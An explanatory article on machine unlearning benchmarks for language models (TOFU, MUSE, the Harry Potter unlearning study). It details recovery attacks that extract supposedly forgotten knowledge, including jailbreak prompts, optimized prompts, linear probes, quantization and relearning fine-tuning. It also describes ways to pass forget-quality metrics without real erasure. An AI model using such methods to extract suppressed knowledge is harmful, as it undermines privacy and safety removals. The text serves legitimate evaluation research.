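# Machine unlearning benchmarks for language models: their baseline methods and their tests for recovering forgotten knowledge

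## What an unlearning benchmark measures and what a recovery test adds

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, that knowledge might be facts about a private person, the text of a novel, or information that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods, and several groups have published benchmarks, which are public packages of data, models and scoring rules for comparing them. A benchmark score usually measures whether the model still shows the knowledge when someone asks for it. Even if it doesn't, the knowledge may remain in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and a recovery test is an attempt to extract it.

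### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reported in February 2026 that people exercise this right more often than most others in the law. Erasing data from a language model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads what the model learns across its weights. In July 2026, the board addressed the data that goes into such models in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board concedes in the draft that there is currently no easy way to make a model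 unlearn what it has learned.

Copyright is another reason for unlearning. Models can reproduce passages from their training text, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), notes that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles. A third reason is safety. A developer may want a model that is good at biology but useless to someone working on a pathogen. In such cases no one has filed a removal request, and often the unwanted knowledge doesn't come from any particular document.

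In the privacy and copyright cases, the clean solution is to remove the data and train the model again, but this is expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars. Removal requests also arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of the benchmarks, gives the example of Alice, who asks for removal, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait for Bob and handle both at once. These constraints explain the interest in methods that adjust the finished model cheaply.

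### Target, unlearned and retrained models

A small invented case fixes the vocabulary. Suppose a developer takes a language model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further, on a small collection of text) on questions and answers about ten novelists. One of them, Petra Holm, born in Tromsø, asks to be taken out. The questions and answers about Holm are the *forget set*. Those about the other nine novelists are the *retain set*, on which the model's performance should stay as it was. The model that has seen all ten is the *target model*. The developer applies a forgetting method to it and gets the *unlearned model*. For comparison, the developer also goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on the nine other novelists only. This is the *retrained model*, which has never seen anything about Holm. (Some benchmarks call it the retain model.)

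The retrained model is the standard because it shows how a model would respond without the forgotten information. When asked where Petra Holm was born, it will probably name somewhere in Scandinavia, based on the name. An unlearned model that still answers "Tromsø" has forgotten too little. One that produces gibberish, or treats Tromsø as far less likely than any other Norwegian town, has overcorrected, and its unusual output reveals that there was something to remove.

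Lee and colleagues write the ideal as *m*(*f*<sub>unlearn</sub>, *D*) ≈ *m*(*f*<sub>retrain</sub>, *D*), meaning that the unlearned and retrained models should score about the same on any metric *m* and any collection of text *D*. A stricter standard, exact unlearning, concerns the models' weights. Training is partly random, so two retraining runs produce slightly different models. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a match between the distribution of models that the forgetting method could produce and the distribution that retraining could produce. No finite list of questions can establish this match, so benchmark scores can only provide evidence of forgetting.

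### What a benchmark contains

A full package has these parts:

- Data: a forget set and a retain set, and sometimes a holdout set of similar text that none of the models saw in training.
- Starting models: the target model, so that everyone begins from the same weights, and where possible the retrained model too.
- Baseline methods: ready-made forgetting methods, with scores, for new methods to beat.
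- Forgetting metrics, such as the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one, or the probability that the model gives to the true answer. Some benchmarks add membership inference, a test of whether a given text was in the training data, and this is where the holdout set comes in.
- Utility metrics, which track how well the model still does everything else.
- Recovery tests. These are the part most often missing.

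The simplest baseline method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set by changing the weights so that the right answers become less probable. Used alone, it tends to damage the rest of the model, so a variant called gradient difference minimizes −*L*(forget set) + *L*(retain set), where *L* is the average loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) included both methods and two others in their benchmark, *TOFU*. They said that all four were weak and meant them as a starting point for others to improve on.

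If a benchmark doesn't include baseline implementations, researchers proposing a new method have to reimplement the existing ones, and they have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully. Even well-meaning researchers end up comparing different things. In *OpenUnlearning*, a library that gathers several benchmarks, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found that a popular method, negative preference optimization (NPO), had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE, while another, RMU, was available only for the benchmark that introduced it.

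Even when methods share code, their ranking can depend on the settings. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared RMU with a TOFU baseline called KL minimization on models that handle images as well as text. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 10<sup>−5</sup>, RMU clearly did better and the baseline seemed to do nothing. At 5×10<sup>−5</sup>, the baseline did better by a wide margin. Either result, published alone, would have looked like a difference between the methods themselves. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that in text models, even the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to score can change the ranking. Dorna and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving every method 27 tuning trials.

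### Kinds of recovery test

A model can score well on all of this and no longer show the knowledge, while its weights still contain it. We call this shallow forgetting here. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier work and concludes that people can often recover what a model has supposedly forgotten. Recovery methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

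Rephrasing is the least demanding recovery test. The tester asks the same question in different words, in another language or in another format, such as multiple choice. Unlearning methods train on particular sentences and may not affect much beyond them. When *TULIP* (2026) used TOFU's own reworded questions to test models unlearned with NPO and with a simpler variant of it, the models' forgetting scores dropped sharply. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing a prompt's keywords can be enough to recover the knowledge.

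Optimized prompts are found by a program rather than written by a tester. The program tries changes to the input, sometimes thousands, and keeps those that make the forgotten answer more likely. The most effective searches use the model's internal gradients, so they require access to its weights, but anyone can type the resulting prompt if it consists of ordinary characters. Some searches instead feed the model sequences of numbers that match no real words. A strong enough search can force a model to produce nearly any text, so Xu and colleagues call for a negative control that runs the same search for strings the model never learned. If the search produces those strings too, the test hasn't shown that it recovered forgotten knowledge.

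A linear probe tests for knowledge without using the model's answer. The tester gives the model questions, records the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the right answers from them. If the classifier succeeds on questions outside its training data, the activations still carry the information, though it is less clear whether the model could ever use it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a toolkit for models that process images and text, reports probe results separately from its other robustness scores for a similar reason. The probe is a separate classifier added to the model, and its predictions are not directly comparable with the model's own.

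Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision, commonly to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If a forgetting method moved one weight from 0.212 to 0.208, and the nearest permitted values are 0.20 and 0.25, both numbers round to 0.20 and the change is lost. Quantization adds no knowledge to the model, so knowledge that reappears must have been there already. The effect depends heavily on the precision. The method introduced in *TULIP* held up at 8 bits, where a weight can take 256 values, but weakened at 4.

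In a relearning attack, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and then questions it again. The fine-tuning text may be unrelated to the topic, from the same field, or part of the forget set itself. *RepSelect* (2026) compared attacks on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, with separate runs using general encyclopedia text, ordinary biology web pages, and a dedicated relearning set. Against every unlearning method tested, the dedicated set was the strongest attack, stronger than quantization as well as the other relearning runs.

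*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why loosely related text can bring back facts it does not contain. Unlearning may teach a model to avoid certain outputs while leaving the structure behind them intact, and text on a related topic then affects that structure more than it affects the avoidance. This explanation covers only knowledge that the model gained through fine-tuning.

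A higher score after fine-tuning is ambiguous, since the new data may have taught the facts again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) addresses this by keeping the tested facts out of the fine-tuning data and applying the same fine-tuning to a retrained model for comparison. If the unlearned model regains Petra Holm's birthplace and the retrained one does not, the unlearned model's weights still held information about it before the fine-tuning.

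### Who is trying to get the knowledge back

These tests assume one of two kinds of adversary. The first is an outsider who can only send prompts and read answers, like most users of a commercial chatbot, but who can rephrase questions and reuse optimized prompts that others have found. The second has the model's weights and can do everything described above. Once a developer releases a model for download, anyone with a suitable computer is in this position. Not every case fits neatly into one of these two kinds. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights, and a developer who quantizes a model to cut running costs may unintentionally restore the forgotten knowledge for every customer.

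How much access a recovery test should give the attacker depends on what the developer has promised. If a company says only that its chatbot will not recite a novel, testing it with rephrased questions and optimized prompts is reasonable. If the company says it has erased a person's data, good behavior under questioning does not show that it has. Maini and colleagues make a similar argument that methods that only add instructions to the prompt give no real privacy under the right to be forgotten. For hazardous knowledge in a downloadable model, a fine-tuning test seems necessary, because a determined user will try fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues ask researchers to publish every recovery score together with the access the attack had. Without that information, readers cannot tell what kind of attack a "robust" method resists.

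### Where the knowledge came from

Benchmarks also differ in how the model acquired the knowledge. TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the material it will later have to forget. WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, and RWKU, which covers famous people, use existing models and target knowledge learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large part of the web.

Fine-tuning makes the experiment cleaner because researchers know exactly where the facts came from and can produce a retrained model with another short fine-tuning run. With pretrained knowledge, nobody can list all the documents responsible, and a true retrained model would require repeating the pretraining. But many real requests concern pretrained knowledge, as *PULSE* (2025) argues in criticizing TOFU and MUSE, and the two kinds of knowledge behave differently.

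Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on both, pairing real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. Scores on the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. They also prove a result about the cost. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle go at no cost to the model's other knowledge, because one can restore the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, under their assumptions, some damage to other knowledge is unavoidable, and the minimum rises with the amount of forgetting demanded. (The free option is less free in TOFU, where the same fine-tuning also taught the retain set.)

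Text-only experiments gave similar results. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata. Fine-tuning models on the forget data before unlearning made the forgetting smoother, and the models kept 10 to 50% more of what they were supposed to retain. Unlearning applied directly to pretrained models was unstable, and either the knowledge tended to come back or the model broke down. Which method looks best may also depend on where the knowledge came from. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), techniques designed to overwrite single facts did better on pretrained knowledge, while basic unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned knowledge.

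So a good score on invented authors is weak evidence that the same method would remove something a model learned in pretraining. Where no retrained model exists, researchers cannot compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material, so they have to rely more on recovery tests. Useful questions about any of these benchmarks are what was released with it, what its paper claimed for the methods it scored, who then tried to recover the knowledge, and how much of it they recovered. It matters who ran the recovery tests because people who test their own method also choose the attacks it has to survive.

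## The Who's Harry Potter model and the first set of recovery tests

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) that they had made a language model forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, for about one GPU-hour, whereas Meta had spent more than 184,000 GPU-hours pretraining it. They wrote that this would "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content" and that its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. The model had learned the books in pretraining, so there was no model retrained without them for comparison. The researchers tested only one model, with a metric they devised themselves, so their work was not a benchmark, though MUSE later adopted the method as a baseline. They also put the model online and asked other people to look for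 remaining knowledge of the books, which let outsiders run a set of recovery tests on it.

### How the method works

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent and found it unpromising. Most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is". And when the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron", lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely word. They wanted to train the model to predict a different word, ideally the one that a model without the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the estimates.

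The first way begins by doing the opposite of forgetting. They trained Llama-2 further on the books, along with synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting "reinforced" model is so full of Harry Potter that it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, without any mention of the books. A word that scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original is probably tied to the books, so the method marks it down:

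*v*<sub>generic</sub> = *v*<sub>baseline</sub> − α · ReLU(*v*<sub>reinforced</sub> − *v*<sub>baseline</sub>)

Here *v* is a model's list of scores for every possible next word, the baseline is the original Llama-2, and α is 5. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that the extra training raised. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 8 and "Tom" a score of 5, and the extra training moves "Ron" to 10 and "Tom" to 4. The formula lowers "Ron" to 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 and leaves "Tom" at 5, so "Tom" becomes the generic prediction.

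The formula fails when the original model is already almost certain of a Harry Potter word, because more training barely raises that word's score. It can also replace one Harry Potter name with another. If the reinforced model has learned that a particular sentence continues with "Hermione", the formula lowers the score for "Hermione", and "Ron" becomes the top prediction.

The second way uses generic replacements. GPT-4 was given passages from the books, listed the names and expressions peculiar to them, and suggested a generic substitute for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, in which Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, Quidditch became Skyball and Harry became Jon. The original Llama-2 then predicted each next word in the translated passages, and these predictions were used in place of those of a model that didn't know the books. But a sentence such as "Harry went up to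 him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would teach the model to complete "my name is" with "Jon". The researchers therefore did not train the model to predict repeated names, and they lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

*Who's Harry Potter?* derived its final labels by taking the scores from the translated passage, subtracting the reinforced model's excess, and keeping the top word at each position. It then fine-tuned Llama-2 on the original text with these labels as the right answers. In one passage, the input mentions Ron and Hermione, but the label is "Jack" where the book has "Harry". The fine-tuning needed about 150 steps.

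Using the reinforced model alone did not change responses to basic prompts about Harry's best friends. Using the replacements alone could match the full method's forgetting score, but it did more damage to general ability.

### The familiarity score and the claim

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had the model continue 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 graded the continuations from 0 to 3. A detail unique to Harry Potter (grade 3) counted as 1, a wizardly detail not hinted at in the prompt (grade 2) counted as 0.2, and anything else counted as zero. The average, which they called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. A second version, which used 30 prompts and added up the probability of book-specific next words, fell from 0.244 to 0.006. Among seven general benchmarks, the largest drop was on a set of hard science questions, from 0.440 to 0.414.

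When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model describes him as a British actor, writer and director. It also lists a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends.

Eldan and Russinovich also reported leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and retained knowledge of the insult "Mudblood". They described this as Wikipedia-level knowledge that didn't require reading the books. They warned that their prompts could miss leaks that a more adversarial tester would find, and that the unusual names in the books may have made unlearning easier. Press coverage mostly left out these caveats. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to Harry Potter to make AI forget about copyright material*, for example, described the method as erasing "all knowledge of the existence of the Harry Potter books".

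*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared the same month, is mainly about a membership inference method, but one of its case studies is an outside audit of the unlearned model. The auditors cut the first four books into about 1,000 chunks and picked out 188 whose membership scores had barely changed after unlearning. They gave the model the first 200 words of each chunk and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story. Because the auditors chose chunks where forgetting seemed to have failed, this figure is weak evidence about the books as a whole.

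They also filtered 1,000 trivia questions in the same way and kept 103. The model correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, and the summoning spell, Accio. Other answers paired a true fact with a false source. For example, the model correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors but attributed it to the "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Eldan and Russinovich had rejected simple renaming because the knowledge would survive under another name, but answers like this one suggest that some knowledge survived their own method in the same way.

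### Eight tests on one model

In February 2024, Lynch, Guo and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to test whether forgotten knowledge could be recovered, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They surveyed the tests in 17 earlier papers. All but one or two papers included basic checks of forgetting. Nine included none of the eight further tests that Lynch and colleagues considered, and no paper included more than two. None included tests in other languages or with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

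They then ran all eight on Microsoft's released unlearned model. Its baseline familiarity score was 0.09, or 77% below Llama-2's, whereas the figures in the original report amount to a drop of about 98%. They used the same kind of grading but a newer version of GPT-4, which may account for some of the difference. Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader and checked the final completions by hand.

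Lynch and colleagues did not grade the results as pass or fail, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| Test | Procedure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other languages | Familiarity prompts in Spanish and Russian | Large drops for both models; the unlearned model stayed below Llama-2 | Passed, on weak evidence |
| 2. Jailbreak prompts | Two prompts urging the model to recall the books | Modest rise above 0.09; gap to Llama-2 below 77% | Partly failed |
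| 3. In-context hints | Opening lines of the first book, or a plot summary | Rise above 0.09; gap to Llama-2 below 77% | Partly failed |
| 4. Further fine-tuning | 800 or 8,000 sentences, about 1% or 10% of the books | With 8,000, familiarity close to Llama-2's original level | Failed |
| 5. Question answering | 1,239 trivia questions, with short answers or two choices | Better than Llama-2 on short answers; slightly worse on two choices | Failed |
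| 6. Latent knowledge | Probes on the activations at each layer | Same accuracy as Llama-2 on easy questions; small gap on hard ones | Failed |
| 7. Prompting baseline | Instructions to behave as if ignorant of the books | Llama-2's familiarity fell, but not to the unlearned model's level | Passed |
| 8. Side effects | 244 prompts on five related subjects | Familiarity fell in four of the five | Failed |

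The first three tests change only the prompt, not the weights. One of the jailbreaks was a plea from someone whose grandmother used to read them the books. Such prompts recovered some knowledge, but the unlearned model still scored below Llama-2 when both got the same prompt. The Spanish and Russian results are harder to interpret because Llama-2 itself did badly in those languages, so there was less knowledge to detect in the first place.

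Fine-tuning worked much better. The attack ran on a single graphics card and adjusted only a small set of added weights. But the training sentences came from the first three books, so some of the gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. Lynch and colleagues gave Llama-2 the same training, and it still did better than the unlearned model. However, Llama-2 already knew the books, so it can't substitute for a model retrained without them. Later attackers avoided part of the problem by fine-tuning on general wiki text about the books.

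The trivia questions are stronger evidence against the original claim because they involve no attack. In the two-choice version, the model only has to print "A" or "B", so it never needs the Harry Potter vocabulary that its fine-tuning taught it to avoid. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because the unlearned model also did well when it had to write a short answer. The format probably matters too, since the fine-tuning taught the model to continue stories differently, and a quiz question doesn't look much like a passage from a novel.

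Linear probes gave similar evidence. On easy questions, probes on the unlearned model found the right answer as accurately as probes on Llama-2, and more accurately than Llama-2 itself did. But the wrong answers to easy questions are implausible, so a model might reject some of them without knowing the books. On hard questions, which are a better test, the gap between probes on the two models was noticeable but fairly small, so the method may have weakened some of the finer knowledge.

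Tests 7 and 8 assess whether the method is worth using. A method that uses GPU time should at least outperform a prompt telling the model to feign ignorance, and this one did. However, Lynch and colleagues tried only two such prompts, one of which told the model that the user would be extremely sad if it showed any knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes examples in which Llama-2, given a similar prompt, says it has never heard of Hagrid. The method's side effects were worse than the general benchmarks had suggested. The unlearned model lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, among other subjects.

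### Whether the original claim was wrong

Eldan and Russinovich claimed that the model could no longer "generate or recall" the material. They were largely right about generation. When given a Harry Potter passage to continue, the model usually wrote something generic, and jailbreaks and hints only partly reversed this. But they were wrong about recall, because the model still answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as before. Ordinary questions were enough to retrieve the knowledge.

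Their metric could not have shown this, because a model's familiarity score rises when it produces names and details unique to the books, and the method trains the model to replace those with generic words. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the metric was especially favorable to the method for this reason. The second familiarity score, based on next-word probabilities, also measured the model's tendency to produce those names and details.

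Other outside researchers soon found more remaining knowledge of Harry Potter in the model. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports that about ten queries were enough to draw explicit mentions of him. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model, when asked "Who is Harry Potter?" in Russian, replied that he is a fictional character from J.K. Rowling's novels. When asked in English, it had described him as a British actor. The Russian result doesn't flatly contradict the language test by Lynch and colleagues, which averaged over many translated story prompts, but it shows that passing that test guarantees little.

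*Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) tested optimized prompts on 300 passages. The model's output overlapped with the book text by 23.6% with these prompts and by 10.2% with ordinary ones. Only a negative control could show how much of the increase comes from memory.

Microsoft's researchers deserve some credit for these findings. They released the weights, which outsiders needed to run the probes and the fine-tuning attack, and Eldan shared evaluation prompts with Lynch and colleagues. But they left the adversarial testing to others, who published the eight tests in a separate paper. No benchmark at the time included a comparable set. TOFU, published a month earlier, had only one of the eight, a check for side effects.

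*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all five from *Eight Methods*, later presented a stronger version of the technique. It trained a model to stay ignorant of the books while an adversary altered the model's activations to bring the text back. For comparison, it also tested the original method, apparently in fresh training runs. The original method scored 0.044 for familiarity on ordinary prompts and at most 0.071 with Spanish prompts, jailbreaks, summaries or book excerpts, while Llama-2 scored at least 0.463 throughout. The stronger version scored between 0.012 and 0.039 on those four variations but lost some general knowledge. The comparison used only familiarity scores and left out the trivia questions and probes, on which Microsoft's model had done worst.

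## TOFU: invented authors and a statistical test of forgetting

Researchers had no copy of Llama-2 trained without the Harry Potter books, so they couldn't know how such a model would have answered the trivia questions. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues avoided this problem with TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of facts about 200 invented authors. Models learn these facts only through fine-tuning, so retraining a model without the facts to be forgotten takes little compute.

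### The invented authors

GPT-4 wrote the biographies. In a first trial with 50 authors and few instructions, it gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, a "magical" writing style, and book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues worried that these patterns would let knowledge from pretraining leak into the test. For the final version, they set details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. GPT-4 then wrote 20 question-answer pairs for each author, or 4,000 in total.

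TOFU has three forget sets, which contain 2, 10 and 20 of its invented authors (1%, 5% and 10%), with 20 questions per author. The remaining authors form the retain set. The utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, three each on the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about general world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, a single value near zero pulls the whole score down.

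The target models were Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Fine-tuning raised the word overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.

### The four baseline losses

In the table, *L* is the average loss on a set of questions. The loss on each question is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). *F* is the forget set and *R* is the retain set.

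| Baseline | Loss to minimize | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −*L*(*F*) | Makes the correct answers about forgotten authors less probable |
| Gradient difference | −*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*) | Does the same while continuing ordinary training on the other authors |
| KL minimization | −*L*(*F*) + KL(target model ‖ current model) on *R* | Does the same while keeping predictions about the other authors close to the target model's |
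| Preference optimization | *L*(*F*<sub>idk</sub>) + *L*(*R*) | Teaches the model to say "I don't know" about forgotten authors |

The third baseline compares the next-token predictions of the model being unlearned with the target model's at every position in the retain text. It uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Gradient difference only raises the probability of the correct token at each position, while the KL term also keeps the probabilities of all the other tokens close to the target model's.

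The first three losses give training no natural stopping point, because a model can always make a correct answer less probable and −*L*(*F*) therefore has no minimum. The fourth loss avoids this by training the model to respond instead with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one."

All four baselines ran for five passes through the forget set, using at most one retain example for each forget example. This kept the compute proportional to the size of the forget set.

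### From one question to a p-value

TOFU's forgetting metric starts with the truth ratio, which compares the probability of false answers with that of the true one. Suppose the target model learned the sentence "Petra Holm was born in Tromsø" about the invented novelist from earlier. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of that exact wording, so the metric instead compares a paraphrase, "Petra Holm's birthplace is Tromsø," with five false versions that name other towns.

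Say the paraphrase has eight tokens and the model gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.0168. Longer sentences are less probable, so the metric takes the eighth root, 0.60, which is a kind of average probability per token. If the false versions come out at 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24, their mean is 0.30, and

truth ratio = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

A value well below 1 means that the model assigns a much higher probability to the true answer than to false ones. The retrained model has not learned the answer, so its ratio might be 0.42 / 0.40 = 1.05.

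A single ratio is weak evidence, because a model with no information about the answer may favor the right town by chance. The metric therefore uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios for all questions in the forget set with the retrained model's. The test statistic *D* is the largest difference, over all values *x*, between the shares of the two models' ratios that are at or below *x*. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.8, but only 45% of the retrained model's are, then *D* is at least 0.25.

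The test converts *D* into a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. With *N* questions, it is approximately

p ≈ 2 · exp(−*N* · *D*²)

as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) shows. TOFU calls this p-value *forget quality*. Above 0.05, the conventional threshold, the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, and researchers count this as a pass.

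The formula makes the score depend heavily on the size of the forget set:

| Forget set | Questions | Forget quality if *D* = 0.25 | Largest *D* that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.000007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.00000000003 | 0.10 |

The same difference between two models can pass on the smallest set and fail by a wide margin on the largest. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Before any unlearning, the target model scores about 5×10<sup>−4</sup> on the 1% set and 10<sup>−19</sup> on the 10% set. Solving the formula for *D* gives about 0.46 on the 1% set and 0.33 on the 10% set, so the difference is smaller on the set with the much lower score.

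Maini and colleagues checked forget quality on models that they knew had never seen the forgotten authors. Pairs of models retrained with different numbers of authors left out scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against each other. The original Llama-2, which had never seen any TOFU data, scored 0.165 on the 1% set but only 0.030 and 0.003 on the larger ones. So a model that knows nothing about the forgotten authors can fail the test, probably because the retrained model has learned TOFU's style from the other authors, which affects how it guesses. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one, which depends on more than ignorance of the forgotten authors.

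### What the baselines scored

No baseline reached 0.05 on the 1% set. The Llama models scored at most 0.01, and the Phi models scored below 0.001. Maini and colleagues also tried ten passes instead of five on Phi, but this did not help.

Some models scored well on the larger sets but had become unusable. Some began to produce gibberish on all four sets of questions after only two passes. One KL-minimization model, asked about an author's future plans, started a sentence about a successful series and ended it with "running running running". When gradient difference succeeded on the 5% set, it did the most damage to answers about the other invented authors, less to answers about real authors and little to answers about world facts.

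Maini and colleagues therefore claimed no success, and the built-in metrics had worked as intended on the methods that TOFU shipped with.

They also described a way to fool forget quality. A model that produces random words may give true and false answers similarly low probabilities, so its truth ratios can look like those of a model that never learned the facts. They relied on the utility score to catch such models, but a model that produces gibberish only when asked about the forgotten authors loses little utility.

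### Later papers reported passes

Other researchers soon reported much better scores. NPO, published in April 2024, penalizes a correct answer relative to its probability under the target model, so the penalty weakens as the answer becomes less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that NPO, combined with training on the retain set, passed the forgetting test's 0.05 threshold even when the model had to forget 20% or 30% of the invented authors. With tuned loss weights, it also passed at 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55.

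Two months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu et al., 2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set, 0.73 on the 5% set and 0.48 on the 10% set. Utility stayed at 0.62, the same as the target model's. The paper's method, ULD, trains a small assistant model to remember only the forget set. To answer a question, the combined system subtracts the assistant's score for each possible next token from the target model's score. If both models give "Tromsø" a high score, the subtraction makes the system less likely to output it.

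ULD leaves the target model's weights unchanged, so anyone who removes the assistant has the original model back. A method can therefore achieve near-perfect forget quality without erasing anything. This matters little if the developer only offers a chatbot, but it rules out ULD for a model that people can download. ULD's score also depended on training the assistant with paraphrases of the forget set. Forget quality on the 10% set was about 0.5 with the paraphrases and at most 10<sup>−7</sup> without them. Since the metric also scores paraphrased answers, some of the gain may come from a closer match to the test.

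When Ji and colleagues reran TOFU's baselines on the 1% forget set, gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.40 and gradient difference reached 0.27. Both scores clearly pass the test, whereas the original paper reported nothing above 0.01 for Llama. The reruns trained for ten epochs instead of five, and the table reports the epoch with the highest forget quality. Ji and colleagues also found that NPO's scores changed with the random seed. With only 40 questions in the set, choices like these can decide whether a method passes.

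In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent on the 1% set and raised forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect. The new score was still a fail but suggested substantial progress, even though the model continued to recite answers from the forget set word for word, including the florist and the game developer. Its forget quality was −31.05 when computed with the original answers instead of paraphrases.

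The same researchers asked several models what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Retrained models guessed plausible jobs, such as videographer or dermatologist. A model unlearned with the inverted hinge loss, a method that three of the researchers had helped to develop, replied "the the the the". On the 10% set, this method had near-optimal forget quality and good utility. So the utility score didn't provide the protection that TOFU's creators had expected. (Dorna and colleagues later tested the reliability of the truth ratio itself.)

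### Ordinary questions in a new arrangement

The TOFU paper raises the question of whether forgetting carries over to different phrasings, but its metric paraphrases only the answers, and the benchmark includes no attack. Other groups later ran relearning attacks on TOFU models. In one of the first outside critiques, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues also used no attack, only sensible English questions on each benchmark's own topic. They work at Carnegie Mellon University, as TOFU's creators did, but had no part in TOFU.

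In a public list of 72 unlearning papers from 2024, 82% measured success with separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

The first change joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retrained model guessed wrongly about the first, Nikolai Abilov, and correctly named the second, Adwoa Ampomah. The "I don't know" baseline refused to answer either question. ECO, a newer method that uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material, classified the whole prompt as harmless and answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author.

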